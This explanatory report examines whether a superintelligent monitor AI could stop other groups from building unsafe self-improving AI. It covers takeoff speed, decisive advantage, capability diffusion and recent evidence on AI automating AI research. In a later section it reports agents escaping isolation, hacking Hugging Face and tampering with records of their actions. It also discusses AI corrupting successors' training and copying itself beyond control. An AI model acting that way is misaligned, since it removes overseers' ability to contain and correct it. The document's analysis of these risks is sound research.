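# Whether a superintelligent monitor could stop others from building an unsafe self-improving AI

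## The question and the terms it uses

A superintelligent monitor is a proposed defence against the danger that some group builds an AI that improves itself beyond human control and has aims that are unsafe for people. A careful developer would first build a safe and more capable system, which would then watch the world for dangerous AI projects and stop them. The idea belongs to a small literature on the risks of advanced AI that took shape in the 2000s. Contributors to that literature disagree about most parts of the proposal, including whether a safe monitor would be any easier to build than the fully safe AI it would give people time to develop.

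Suppose one developer has a system that is far better than any human team at science, programming and planning, and has good grounds for thinking it safe. On another continent, a second group that nobody outside it has heard of is a few months from finishing an AI that can redesign itself. The group has taken no particular care over what that AI will aim at. Can the first system stop the group from finishing it? In this report, the first system is the monitor, and the second group is a third party, meaning any developer other than the monitor's own.

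Someone could build an unsafe self-improving AI without malice or an unlikely coincidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has long argued that other superintelligences would follow the first. Its 2013 *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* estimates that other labs or even independent programmers would be "only weeks or decades away" from a second one, and then a third. That range is very wide, and a monitor with decades to prepare would have a different job from one with weeks. The question matters only if a single unsafe project is enough to do irreversible harm, which is disputed.

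### The terms

A self-improving AI can make itself more capable, or design more capable successors, with little or no human help. In a 1965 passage that MIRI quotes, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines would then design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion, however. Eurisko, an early program, improved itself within a limited domain and never came near general intelligence.

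A team that uses AI tools to write better AI tools does not yet have a self-improving AI either, because people still do much of the work. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated this distinction by email. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that people working with computers were very different from a program that modifies its own source code until it is smarter than they are. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, expected developers to use early versions of a system to build the later ones, much as programmers use a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) to compile its own next version. If Tallinn was right, a project may move from ordinary engineering to self-improvement with no clear boundary between them, and a monitor would have to decide when to step in.

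The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, so it was a narrow AI, meaning one that is very capable in some domains but not in general. The MIRI researchers Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a higher bar than Bostrom, writing of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". This difference matters for a monitor, which would have to outdo organised groups that may have capable AI of their own. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, asked only for a "mildly superhuman" guardian. But he explained that this might mean as far above humans as humans are above apes, and such a system would seem to meet Bostrom's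 definition.

A friendly AI is one whose aims stay good for humans even as it becomes far more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was the first book-length treatment of it. An AI that cures diseases for people, rewrites itself many times and still puts their interests first would qualify, but behaving well today is not enough. A designer must find good aims and also build a system that keeps them while it edits its own code. MIRI regards the second task as perhaps the main difficulty.

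An unfriendly AI lacks such aims, but it need not be hostile. An introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), illustrated "unFriendly" with the evil machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, but these writers worry more about indifference. In a line of Yudkowsky's that MIRI quotes, the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but people are made of atoms that it could use for something else. MIRI gives the example of a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness, which might find it easier to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world they would enjoy. Tallinn pointed to the many species that people have wiped out as a side effect of doing other things. A well-meaning group can therefore build an unfriendly AI, so a monitor could not identify the dangerous projects by looking for malice.

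Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff might last decades, long enough for governments to pass laws and rival labs to catch up, while a fast one might be over in days. Karnofsky's notes from a 2011 phone call with Tallinn described a "hard takeoff" as one "that doesn't give humans time to react". When Tallinn edited his remarks for publication, he instead described transitions that people can neither correct on the way nor reverse afterwards. Karnofsky asked about the change, and Tallinn offered a sentence that combined the two ideas. The two ideas differ, because a slow change can be irreversible, and a change too quick for people might not be too quick for a monitor that works at machine speed. Much of a monitor's appeal comes from that second possibility.

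A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else (Bostrom's full phrase is "decisive strategic advantage"). Most leads fall short of this. For example, only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in a paper on AI arms races, argued that an intelligence explosion would make short leads matter much more, because it speeds up all later research. A rival a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind, and a lead that large is much more likely than a one-generation lead to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent. Karnofsky imagined a developer with a lead of only one day. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* is more cautious, suggesting that sole possession of superintelligence might prove overwhelming but that the comparison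 with nuclear weapons may exaggerate how soon the effects would arrive.

A singleton, also Bostrom's term, is a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world. Tallinn explained it as "an all-controlling world government", but an AI or a treaty body with real power to enforce its decisions could also be one. The definition doesn't imply that a singleton is good or bad. Whoever holds a decisive advantage could use it to become a singleton. A monitor that could stop any AI project anywhere would be a singleton in at least that one matter, even if it left everything else alone.

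### How the question arose

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. It is mostly about how to design a benevolent goal system and how an AI's psychology would differ from a person's. But Yudkowsky was already considering what other developers might do. A draft he circulated on a mailing list that year listed a part on policy in its table of contents, with minus signs next to regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) and a plus sign next to "selective support".

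Ten years later the institute still described its task as a race. In February 2011 its staff told Karnofsky (2011) of GiveWell that their mission was ultimately to make sure that friendly AI "gets built before" unfriendly AI. Building friendly AI first does not by itself stop others from building unfriendly AI, so the race only makes sense if the winner can then do something about them.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, had approached this through international politics. Several authors wanted regulation to slow AI development, and their critics replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, as it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) examines how far the nuclear comparison holds. In a 2011 paper, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong argued that states have stronger reasons to agree on controlling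 AI than on controlling nuclear weapons, because merely developing a self-improving AI endangers everyone. They also argued that states would have more trouble agreeing. A cheat needs only skilled people and computing hardware, whereas a nuclear programme needs rare materials and large equipment, and a cheat who succeeded might be strong enough to withstand the punishment. Near the end, they outlined the monitor in two sentences as a possible solution. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else from then on.

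Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke within weeks, on 10 May 2011, and then wrote to each other until 24 June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. The institute's staff had named Tallinn as one of their most impressive supporters, a man who had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and found none. Karnofsky had replied that talking to Tallinn might change his own mind. In the exchange, they argued about whether the institute's work was of any use. The idea of a monitor came up because Karnofsky thought that some team with powerful AI tools might gain control of the world's resources and stop everyone else's AI projects, which would leave no use for research on friendly AI. He offered this as a forecast and a reason for scepticism, not as a defence he recommended.

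Amodei's objection was more basic, and it applies to the vocabulary above. He found the framework of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he thought the most likely possibility was that the concepts "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Nobody on the call could rule that out. Karnofsky later cited the transcript in a public critique of the institute, where he called its arguments too vague for a tight rebuttal.

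Goertzel's essay of 5 September 2011 explicitly proposed such a monitor. His "AI nanny" would guard humanity for a limited time, 200 years in his sketch, while people worked out how to create something better. An academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, followed in 2012. Its abstract also allows for a nanny that permanently prevents superintelligence. In the same year, Muehlhauser and Salamon raised a lasting objection to the proposal. According to LessWrong's summary, they held that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly AI.

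Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the terms "decisive strategic advantage" and "singleton" to a much wider readership. Tallinn had passed one part of it on to Karnofsky in 2011, a classification of AIs into oracles (which answer questions), genies (which fulfil wishes) and sovereigns (which have an open-ended mandate to act in the world). A monitor that acted on its own judgement would be a sovereign, while one that reported each suspect project and waited for an order would be closer to a genie and slower to act.

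Under recent proposals, human institutions would do much of the monitor's job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI researchers, includes ways to locate and monitor existing AI chips. This is close to the arms control that Shulman considered in 2009.

### What the defence requires

For the monitor to prevent the second group's AI in the case at the start, five things must hold.

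1. The monitor exists before the dangerous project succeeds. If the second group finishes first, its AI may already be beyond anyone's power to stop, the monitor's included.
2. The monitor finds the project. The second group may be hiding, or it may merely be small and obscure.
3. The monitor recognises the project as dangerous. Finding a building full of computers does not settle what the people inside are making, or whether its aims will stay good once it is more capable than they are.
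4. The monitor stops the project in time. It needs some means of acting, whether that is a warning to a government, a cyberattack or physical force, and the means must work faster than the takeoff.
5. The monitor is itself safe. Its own aims must stay good for people, and the people who command it must not turn it to conquest. Karnofsky worried more about a person using a powerful AI to gain control of the world than about an AI with a disastrous goal of its own.

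The defence works only if all five conditions hold. Tallinn used what he called the "too many ANDs" heuristic against one of Karnofsky's scenarios, and it applies here as well. The chance that the defence works is the chance that the monitor exists in time, multiplied by the chance that it then finds the project, and so on down the list, with each chance estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If each condition were 90 per cent likely on that basis, the defence would have about a 59 per cent chance of working (0.9⁵). The 90 per cent is only an illustration; no one has measured any of these probabilities.

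They also conflict with each other. A more capable monitor should be better at finding, recognising and stopping projects, but it may take longer to build and be harder to make safe. A developer who rushes to be first has less time to check what it has built. If the monitor arrives late or overlooks a project, the world is roughly where it would have been without one, except that people may have relaxed their other precautions. If the monitor is unsafe, however, its builders have created the kind of AI they set out to prevent and given it surveillance of everyone else.

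A monitor might be worth building even if it isn't certain to work. Goertzel granted that his nanny would carry risks of its own, and said the question was whether building it was better than the alternatives. On that view, whether a 59 per cent chance is a good bet depends on how likely a catastrophe is without any monitor and on how much of the other 41 per cent consists of monitors that turn out to be unsafe.

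## Whether one unsafe project would be enough

Requiring a monitor to stop every unsafe AI project makes sense only if a single failure would leave nobody able to shut that project down. Regulators in other industries do not usually try to prevent every accident. When a badly run chemical plant poisons a town, they close it and write new rules for the others. The claim that nobody could shut down the unsafe project combines five premises, and how it weakens depends on which of them is false.

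1. Some project builds a self-improving AI. If none ever does, AI advances at the pace of human research teams, and the danger that remains is people misusing very capable tools.
2. The AI then becomes more capable faster than anyone outside the project can respond. If the takeoff is slow, ordinary laws and an inspectorate could do the monitor's job.
3. The gain in capability becomes a decisive advantage. If it does not, the AI may be cleverer than any person and still depend on other people's power stations, factories and armies. It could do serious harm without ending human control.
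4. The AI's aims are not good for people. If they are, the project has built a friendly AI, and a monitor that stopped it would have made a mistake.
5. Nobody can reverse the result. If people can, even a very bad failure is one that they survive and learn from.

Tallinn's complaint about "too many ANDs" applies here too. If each of the five premises had a 40 per cent chance of holding for a given project, provided the earlier ones held, that project would have only about a 1 per cent chance of causing irreversible disaster (0.4⁵). The usual reply is that there will be more than one project.

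### From one project to many

Suppose n projects run independently, and each has probability p of ending in irreversible disaster. Each project avoids disaster with probability 1 − p, so all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 projects independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With ten projects it is just under 10 per cent, and with 300 it is about 95 per cent. Even if the risk from each project is small, a disaster becomes more likely than not once enough developers accept that risk. How many groups could run such a project is a separate question.

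The chance of at least one disaster is the right quantity to calculate only if disasters are irreversible. A hundred projects, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, would produce one disaster on average. If people could repair the damage, they would weigh it against the benefits of the other ninety-nine projects. If the first disaster is final, all that matters is whether one happens.

The weak point is the assumption that the projects are independent. Whether self-improvement can be fast, and whether a lead in software can overcome armies, depend on facts about the world that will hold for most projects or for hardly any. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no project could ever do irreversible harm, and a 10 per cent chance that every project carries a 10 per cent risk of it. The average risk per project is still 1 per cent, but the chance of disaster from a hundred projects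 is about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if they were independent. Shared methods also link the projects' risks. If most developers rely on the same safety technique, a hidden flaw in it could cause all their projects to fail, and a good fix could save them all.

Correlation of this kind makes disaster less likely overall, but it also makes a monitor that catches only some projects less useful. If the risks are independent, stopping half of the hundred projects cuts the chance of disaster from 63 per cent to about 40. In the correlated example, stopping half barely changes the chance, because if the world is the dangerous one, the remaining fifty projects are still nearly certain to produce a disaster. The monitor would have to stop almost all the projects to make much difference.

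The formula also assumes that every project runs to completion, whatever happens to the others, and a monitor would change that. Suppose projects finish one after another, and each has a 1 per cent chance (p) of disaster and a 4 per cent chance (q) of producing a safe monitor that stops all later projects. The chance that disaster comes first in a series of n projects is p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ), or about 20 per cent for a hundred projects. The 4 per cent is invented, so the example shows only that a monitor helps by ending the series early. How much it helps depends on how likely each project is to produce a safe monitor compared with a disaster.

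### Why the least cautious developer decides

Real projects would not all carry the same risk. If ninety-nine developers each had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and one had a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance of disaster would be about 55 per cent, nearly all of it from the riskiest developer.

Recklessness is the obvious reason for such differences. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a mechanism that works even among careful, well-meaning people, when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Most think publication too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

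Suppose each member of a group estimates, with some error, whether an action would do more good than harm. If any member can act alone, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic estimate is favourable, even if the average estimate is not. For example, suppose that launching a certain kind of AI would do one unit of net harm, and that developers' estimates vary independently around the truth in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each developer then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the launch is a good idea. The chance that at least one launches is 58 per cent with five developers and 97 per cent with twenty. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the lot was worth.

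Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that people in this position should hold back, for instance by deferring to the judgement of the group. Developers who had read the paper might do so, but the outcome depends on the developer least inclined to hold back. Each additional developer adds less risk if they all work from the same evidence and make the same mistakes.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to the monitor's builders. Switching on a system that can intervene anywhere in the world is a unilateral act. If several groups were considering it, the first to go ahead would probably be one that had overestimated how safe its system was.

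### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the two-year takeoff

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) stated his positions on nearly all of the five premises but left the justifications for another time. He wrote that an AI at some point becomes able to improve itself strongly and repeatedly, and that its capability then climbs to near the limits of its hardware. He expected an AI to gain this ability by the time it was slightly beyond human level and could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before. He thought a small group of programmers could take an AI that far because, in his view, intelligence consists mostly of a few deep insights about architecture rather than a large store of knowledge.

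He expected a fast takeoff but said that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". He supported this by counting the sequential steps a two-gigahertz processor can perform, which is about 10¹⁵ in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. He called the four powers of ten between a week and a century a narrow window.

In what he called the default case, researchers with shallow insights build an AI whose values drift as it haphazardly changes itself. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, and whatever values it has at that point become permanent.

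The economist Robin Hanson, who had been debating Yudkowsky on the same blog, pointed out in the comments that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a takeoff inside one project, and that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Another commenter asked what the project would do if an insider threatened to go public. Others mentioned Apple's non-disclosure agreements and the source code of Google and hedge funds, which outsiders rarely see. These examples only partly support Yudkowsky, because outsiders know that Google's code exists and roughly what it can do, and knowing that much about an AI project might be enough for a government to act.

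Hanson also disagreed about where the gains would go. In his posts from that period he expected AI to improve through many modest innovations by different teams, who would sell them, license them and copy one another. Growth might become very fast, but it would be spread across the whole economy. Farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously without putting one small group far enough ahead to rule everyone else. If Hanson is right, one unsafe project would be surrounded by others nearly as capable, though they might not be able to contain it.

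Events since 2008 do not fit either picture well. Frontier AI has come from large companies spending enormous sums, not from a few programmers with a deep insight. Most of the computing also goes to trial and error. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. That looks more like Hanson's many innovations. But frontier development is concentrated in a few firms rather than spread across a whole economy.

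Another objection in the comments was that an AI might learn to tidy up some part of its code, become a little faster and then find nothing else it could improve, as automatic tools for cleaning up code have done for decades. A later commenter answered that each improvement should make the next one quicker to find, but admitted that later improvements might also be harder to find and worth less. Economists now try to measure which effect is stronger.

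### A reckless user could be enough

The danger might not depend on self-improvement. In an email of 26 May 2011, during his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky described an AI that, like Google Maps, would tell its user which actions would achieve a goal but would not carry them out. He thought the first "reckless and unethical" person to switch on such a system "probably wins, with or without self-modification", because it would quickly give them superweapons. He thought a week's head start would be plenty.

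Karnofsky gave two reasons for expecting the user to leave the system's code alone. First, evolution took millions of years of trial and error to produce the human ability to predict things, and an AI with a copy of that ability on better hardware might have no quick way to improve on it. Second, an AI able to improve itself usefully could probably already design the weapons, so a greedy user would go straight for those and would be especially unwilling to let the AI rewrite itself beyond recognition. Tallinn doubted the first reason because human intelligence is recent in evolutionary terms and evolution had to build it from unsuitable materials. He also thought competition would push users to make their systems stronger.

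If Karnofsky was right, the first two premises can be replaced by a simpler one, that somebody gets a powerful enough system first. The aims that matter would then be the user's, but the user would still need to gain a decisive advantage that nobody could undo. Past dictators have relied on soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating important functions of the state could reduce how much human cooperation a ruler needs. A monitor would then have to watch more than the laboratories where an AI was improving itself, because the danger might come from someone using a finished system.

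### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

The rest of the argument depends heavily on speed, and there is now some evidence about it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2026 that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI, which helps to build better AI still) "is starting to happen across the industry". It also cites a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk.

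Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, collected the companies' own figures. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic's models did the rating, according to its September post on these measurements.

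A company can hand over much of its work to AI without going much faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. If AI did 80 per cent of a job instantly, the other 20 per cent would still limit the speed-up to a factor of five.

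Estimates differ on how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the speed-up it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees sharply and guesses that making research labour about five times faster would be enough. If staff really are working four times faster, as some at Anthropic report, the pace would already be close to doubling on Redwood's estimate, while on Anthropic's, doubling it would require staff to work about forty times faster.

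Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps speeding up even if nobody adds people or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when the AI becomes more capable;
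- how much more capable the AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

The product has to exceed 1. They set the return to research effort at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort that goes into them have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

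Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a more recent model made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent a point.

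The threshold is uncertain as well. The annual tripling comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only one stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate for the whole process, which puts the gain at tenfold a year. Using that figure, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below their 9 per cent but still above what METR's survey implies. They conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining now, but is getting stronger and could soon become so. That seems a fair reading, though neither number is very reliable.

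Chan and colleagues considered what would happen once AI did all the research. They used a quantity, r, which compares the growth of the automated workforce with the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. The central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and the 90 per cent intervals for two of them extend below 1.

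With average values from those estimates, each doubling in software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. Those 17 months are close to the two years that Yudkowsky allowed, although Chan and colleagues assume full automation and no other bottlenecks.

Several bottlenecks could plausibly slow an intelligence explosion. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce one if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether it does. Training runs can take three months or more. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the time each trip round the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time, matters more than most models allow. However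 quickly the improvements grow, growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation took three months, a two-year takeoff would have eight steps. The steps might be very large, but outsiders would have some time to respond between them.

An acceleration also might not last or extend to everything. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. For example, if two stages of training used equal amounts of compute and AI eliminated the compute needed for one, the total would only halve. They also think that in the near term, acceleration is more likely to be narrow than broad, and concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics.

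In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8 per cent. Those forecasts predate most of the evidence above. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that extreme scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance, and that existing evidence is too thin for forecasting. A monitor might therefore have to be ready before anyone knew whether it was necessary.

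### How a short lead could grow

Fast progress creates the danger the argument describes only if it separates one project from the rest. Shulman and Armstrong expected it to, and Ord agrees. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about companies with fairly small differences in technical skill.

The figures from Chan and colleagues show how a constant lead in time could become a much larger lead in software quality. They cite a May 2026 finding that openly available models lag the best closed ones by four months. At the start of their 17-month path, a four-month lead amounts to a little less than one doubling of software quality. By the end, the leader's software is more than twenty times better than that of a rival following exactly the same path four months behind.

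Hanson's argument therefore depends on whether imitation speeds up as much as invention does. If the leader finds a new technique every few days and rivals can copy each one in days, the gap stays modest. If copying still takes four months, because outsiders have to see a product before they can work out how it was made, the gap becomes very large. A leader that uses its best systems internally and releases nothing would be especially hard to copy.

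*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a LessWrong post from around 2010, also casts doubt on a stable balance between rivals. It considers an AI whose self-improvement soon hits hard limits, but which might still become powerful enough to take over cars, satellites and factories. As such systems gain control of the computers and factories they depend on, the first to reach a given size should grow faster than its rivals. The post supports this only with reasoning and invented numbers, and it leaves out what rivals and governments would do in the meantime.

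Better software alone is not a decisive advantage. Chan and colleagues think that a state could turn a modest military lead, for example in cyberspace, into a decisive one. But they concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments take time and new materials need supply chains. An advantage confined to hacking could cripple a country without giving the attacker control of it.

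The amount of compute a project has also matters. Chan and colleagues estimate that a company with OpenAI's resources could run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million expert researchers, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. A group with a thousandth of that compute could run between 2,000 and 200,000. That would still be a formidable research organisation, so a small project might be worth worrying about. But the group would first need an expert-level system, and it would start far behind companies that could run a thousand times as many researchers.

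### Whether people could take it back

The behaviour of current AI systems gives some support to the premise about aims. In July 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on tests of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, all without being asked to. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose track of what its systems are doing, though not that a far more capable system would have aims that are bad for people.

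Automated research could make faults in an AI's aims accumulate. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company's worry that rare cases of bad aims could compound over successive systems, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Chan and colleagues add that a system with bad aims might deliberately corrupt the training of its successors. If so, a project that began with a nearly safe AI could end with an unsafe one, even if nobody made a careless decision.

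There is much less evidence that a failure would be irreversible. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents and moved to contain them, so people could still intervene in that case. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain. A company can, at least in principle, shut down an AI that runs only on its own servers, but that may not be possible once the AI has copied itself to thousands of machines in many countries. The time available for stopping a project would then end when copies began running on machines that its developers did not control, which could happen long before the takeoff was complete.

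## How many projects would have to be watched

A monitor's workload depends on how many groups could build a dangerous system, and that number rises as the cost of building one falls. Perhaps only a handful of companies could afford to build one at first, but a university department might be able to afford the same capability a few years later. The builder would therefore want the monitor running while few groups can build such a system.

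### Why the frontier gets dearer while everything behind it gets cheaper

Better chips provide more computing per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each unit of computing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of this progress in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more groups can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better system, so the biggest spenders also move ahead. Capabilities spread, but large investors still tend to reach new ones first.

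In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label pictures with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. The computing available per dollar had been doubling about every two years, and better algorithms had been halving the computing needed about every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost by a factor of about 160 over four years, close to the actual factor of at least 200. Meanwhile, the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling about every six months, which implies that the cost of the largest run almost tripled each year, even with cheaper chips.

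Those figures end in 2022. Cunningham and colleagues list newer estimates for language models, which put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at threefold or tenfold. If chips keep improving at the old rate, the cost of training a system to a fixed capability would fall about fourfold each year on the lower estimate and fourteenfold on the higher one. After three years, a system that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $13 million on the lower estimate, which most organisations still couldn't afford, or about $350,000 on the higher one, which all but a few could.

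Data from the research organisation Epoch AI fit the lower estimate reasonably well. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to train DeepSeek-V3, which was released 21 months later and scores higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. That is about a sixth of the computing, or a nearly threefold reduction per year. Among the largest training runs, Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), which it labels speculative, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 24 times GPT-4's. Six months later another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K2.5, which has about the same score as Grok 4 and used little more than 1 per cent as much computing. Pairs of models are weak evidence, because one developer may have used its computing badly.

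All these figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. Experiments used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and a group that copies a known method can skip many of them. The cost to such a group may therefore fall faster than the cost of the final training run.

Suppose the number of organisations that can afford a project is inversely proportional to its cost, so that ten times as many can find $100 million as can find $1 billion. If five could afford a dangerous system when it first became possible, then on the lower estimate of efficiency gains about 21 could a year later, 90 after two years and 380 after three. On the higher estimate, about 1,000 could after two years. Most would never try, but the monitor would not know in advance which ones would. Even a small fraction trying could add a lot of risk, by the formula for many projects.

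Late projects might matter less than early ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their stronger models defensively, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. A dangerous hacking system might then be fairly harmless by the time a university could build it. They warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to self-improving AI. A latecomer would face a much stronger incumbent, but that would help only if the incumbent was safe and willing to act.

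### The routes by which capability spreads

Cheaper computing is the route a monitor could most easily see. In Palladium's 2019 interview *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, Tallinn said that concentrations of computing power are hard to hide, because satellites and other means can reveal the number of processors and the energy they draw. He thought it sensible to prepare to regulate them, without yet being sure that anyone should. A monitor could help keep count, but it could slow the spread of chips only if it had power over the companies that make and sell them, or over governments with power over those companies. Counting also gets harder over time. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the smallest site worth watching shrinks by two-thirds each year.

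Tallinn considered algorithms very hard to regulate. Different teams can find the same improvement independently, and a monitor would have to watch researchers' conversations to prevent that. Published methods are a little easier to control, because somebody decides to publish them. A monitor could warn an author or a journal beforehand, and the leading companies already keep some of their advances private. After publication, a monitor could only note who seemed to be using the method.

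Some developers also release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Others can then use the model without paying to train it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that the developer can no longer monitor users, withdraw the model or keep its safeguards in place, since anyone can copy the weights and remove the safeguards. A monitor could test a model before its release and object, but after the release it would have to find every copy.

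Theft has the same effect without the developer's consent. A monitor could probably do more about theft than about the other routes, since a system good at finding security flaws could find them in the laboratories' networks before thieves did. But developers would have to give the monitor deep access to their most valuable files, and a fault in it would then expose every developer's files at once. A thief would still need enough chips to run what they had stolen.

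Staff who change jobs take their knowledge of methods with them. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked on uranium centrifuges for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s and took designs home to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. An AI project needs no rare materials, and a new employer may already own the computers, so it could use what a recruit knows much sooner. An engineer who explains a training method may save the employer months of experiments. Employment law could slow this down through long notice periods or bans on joining competitors. A monitor would add little except surveillance of people who had mostly done nothing wrong.

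### How far behind the followers are

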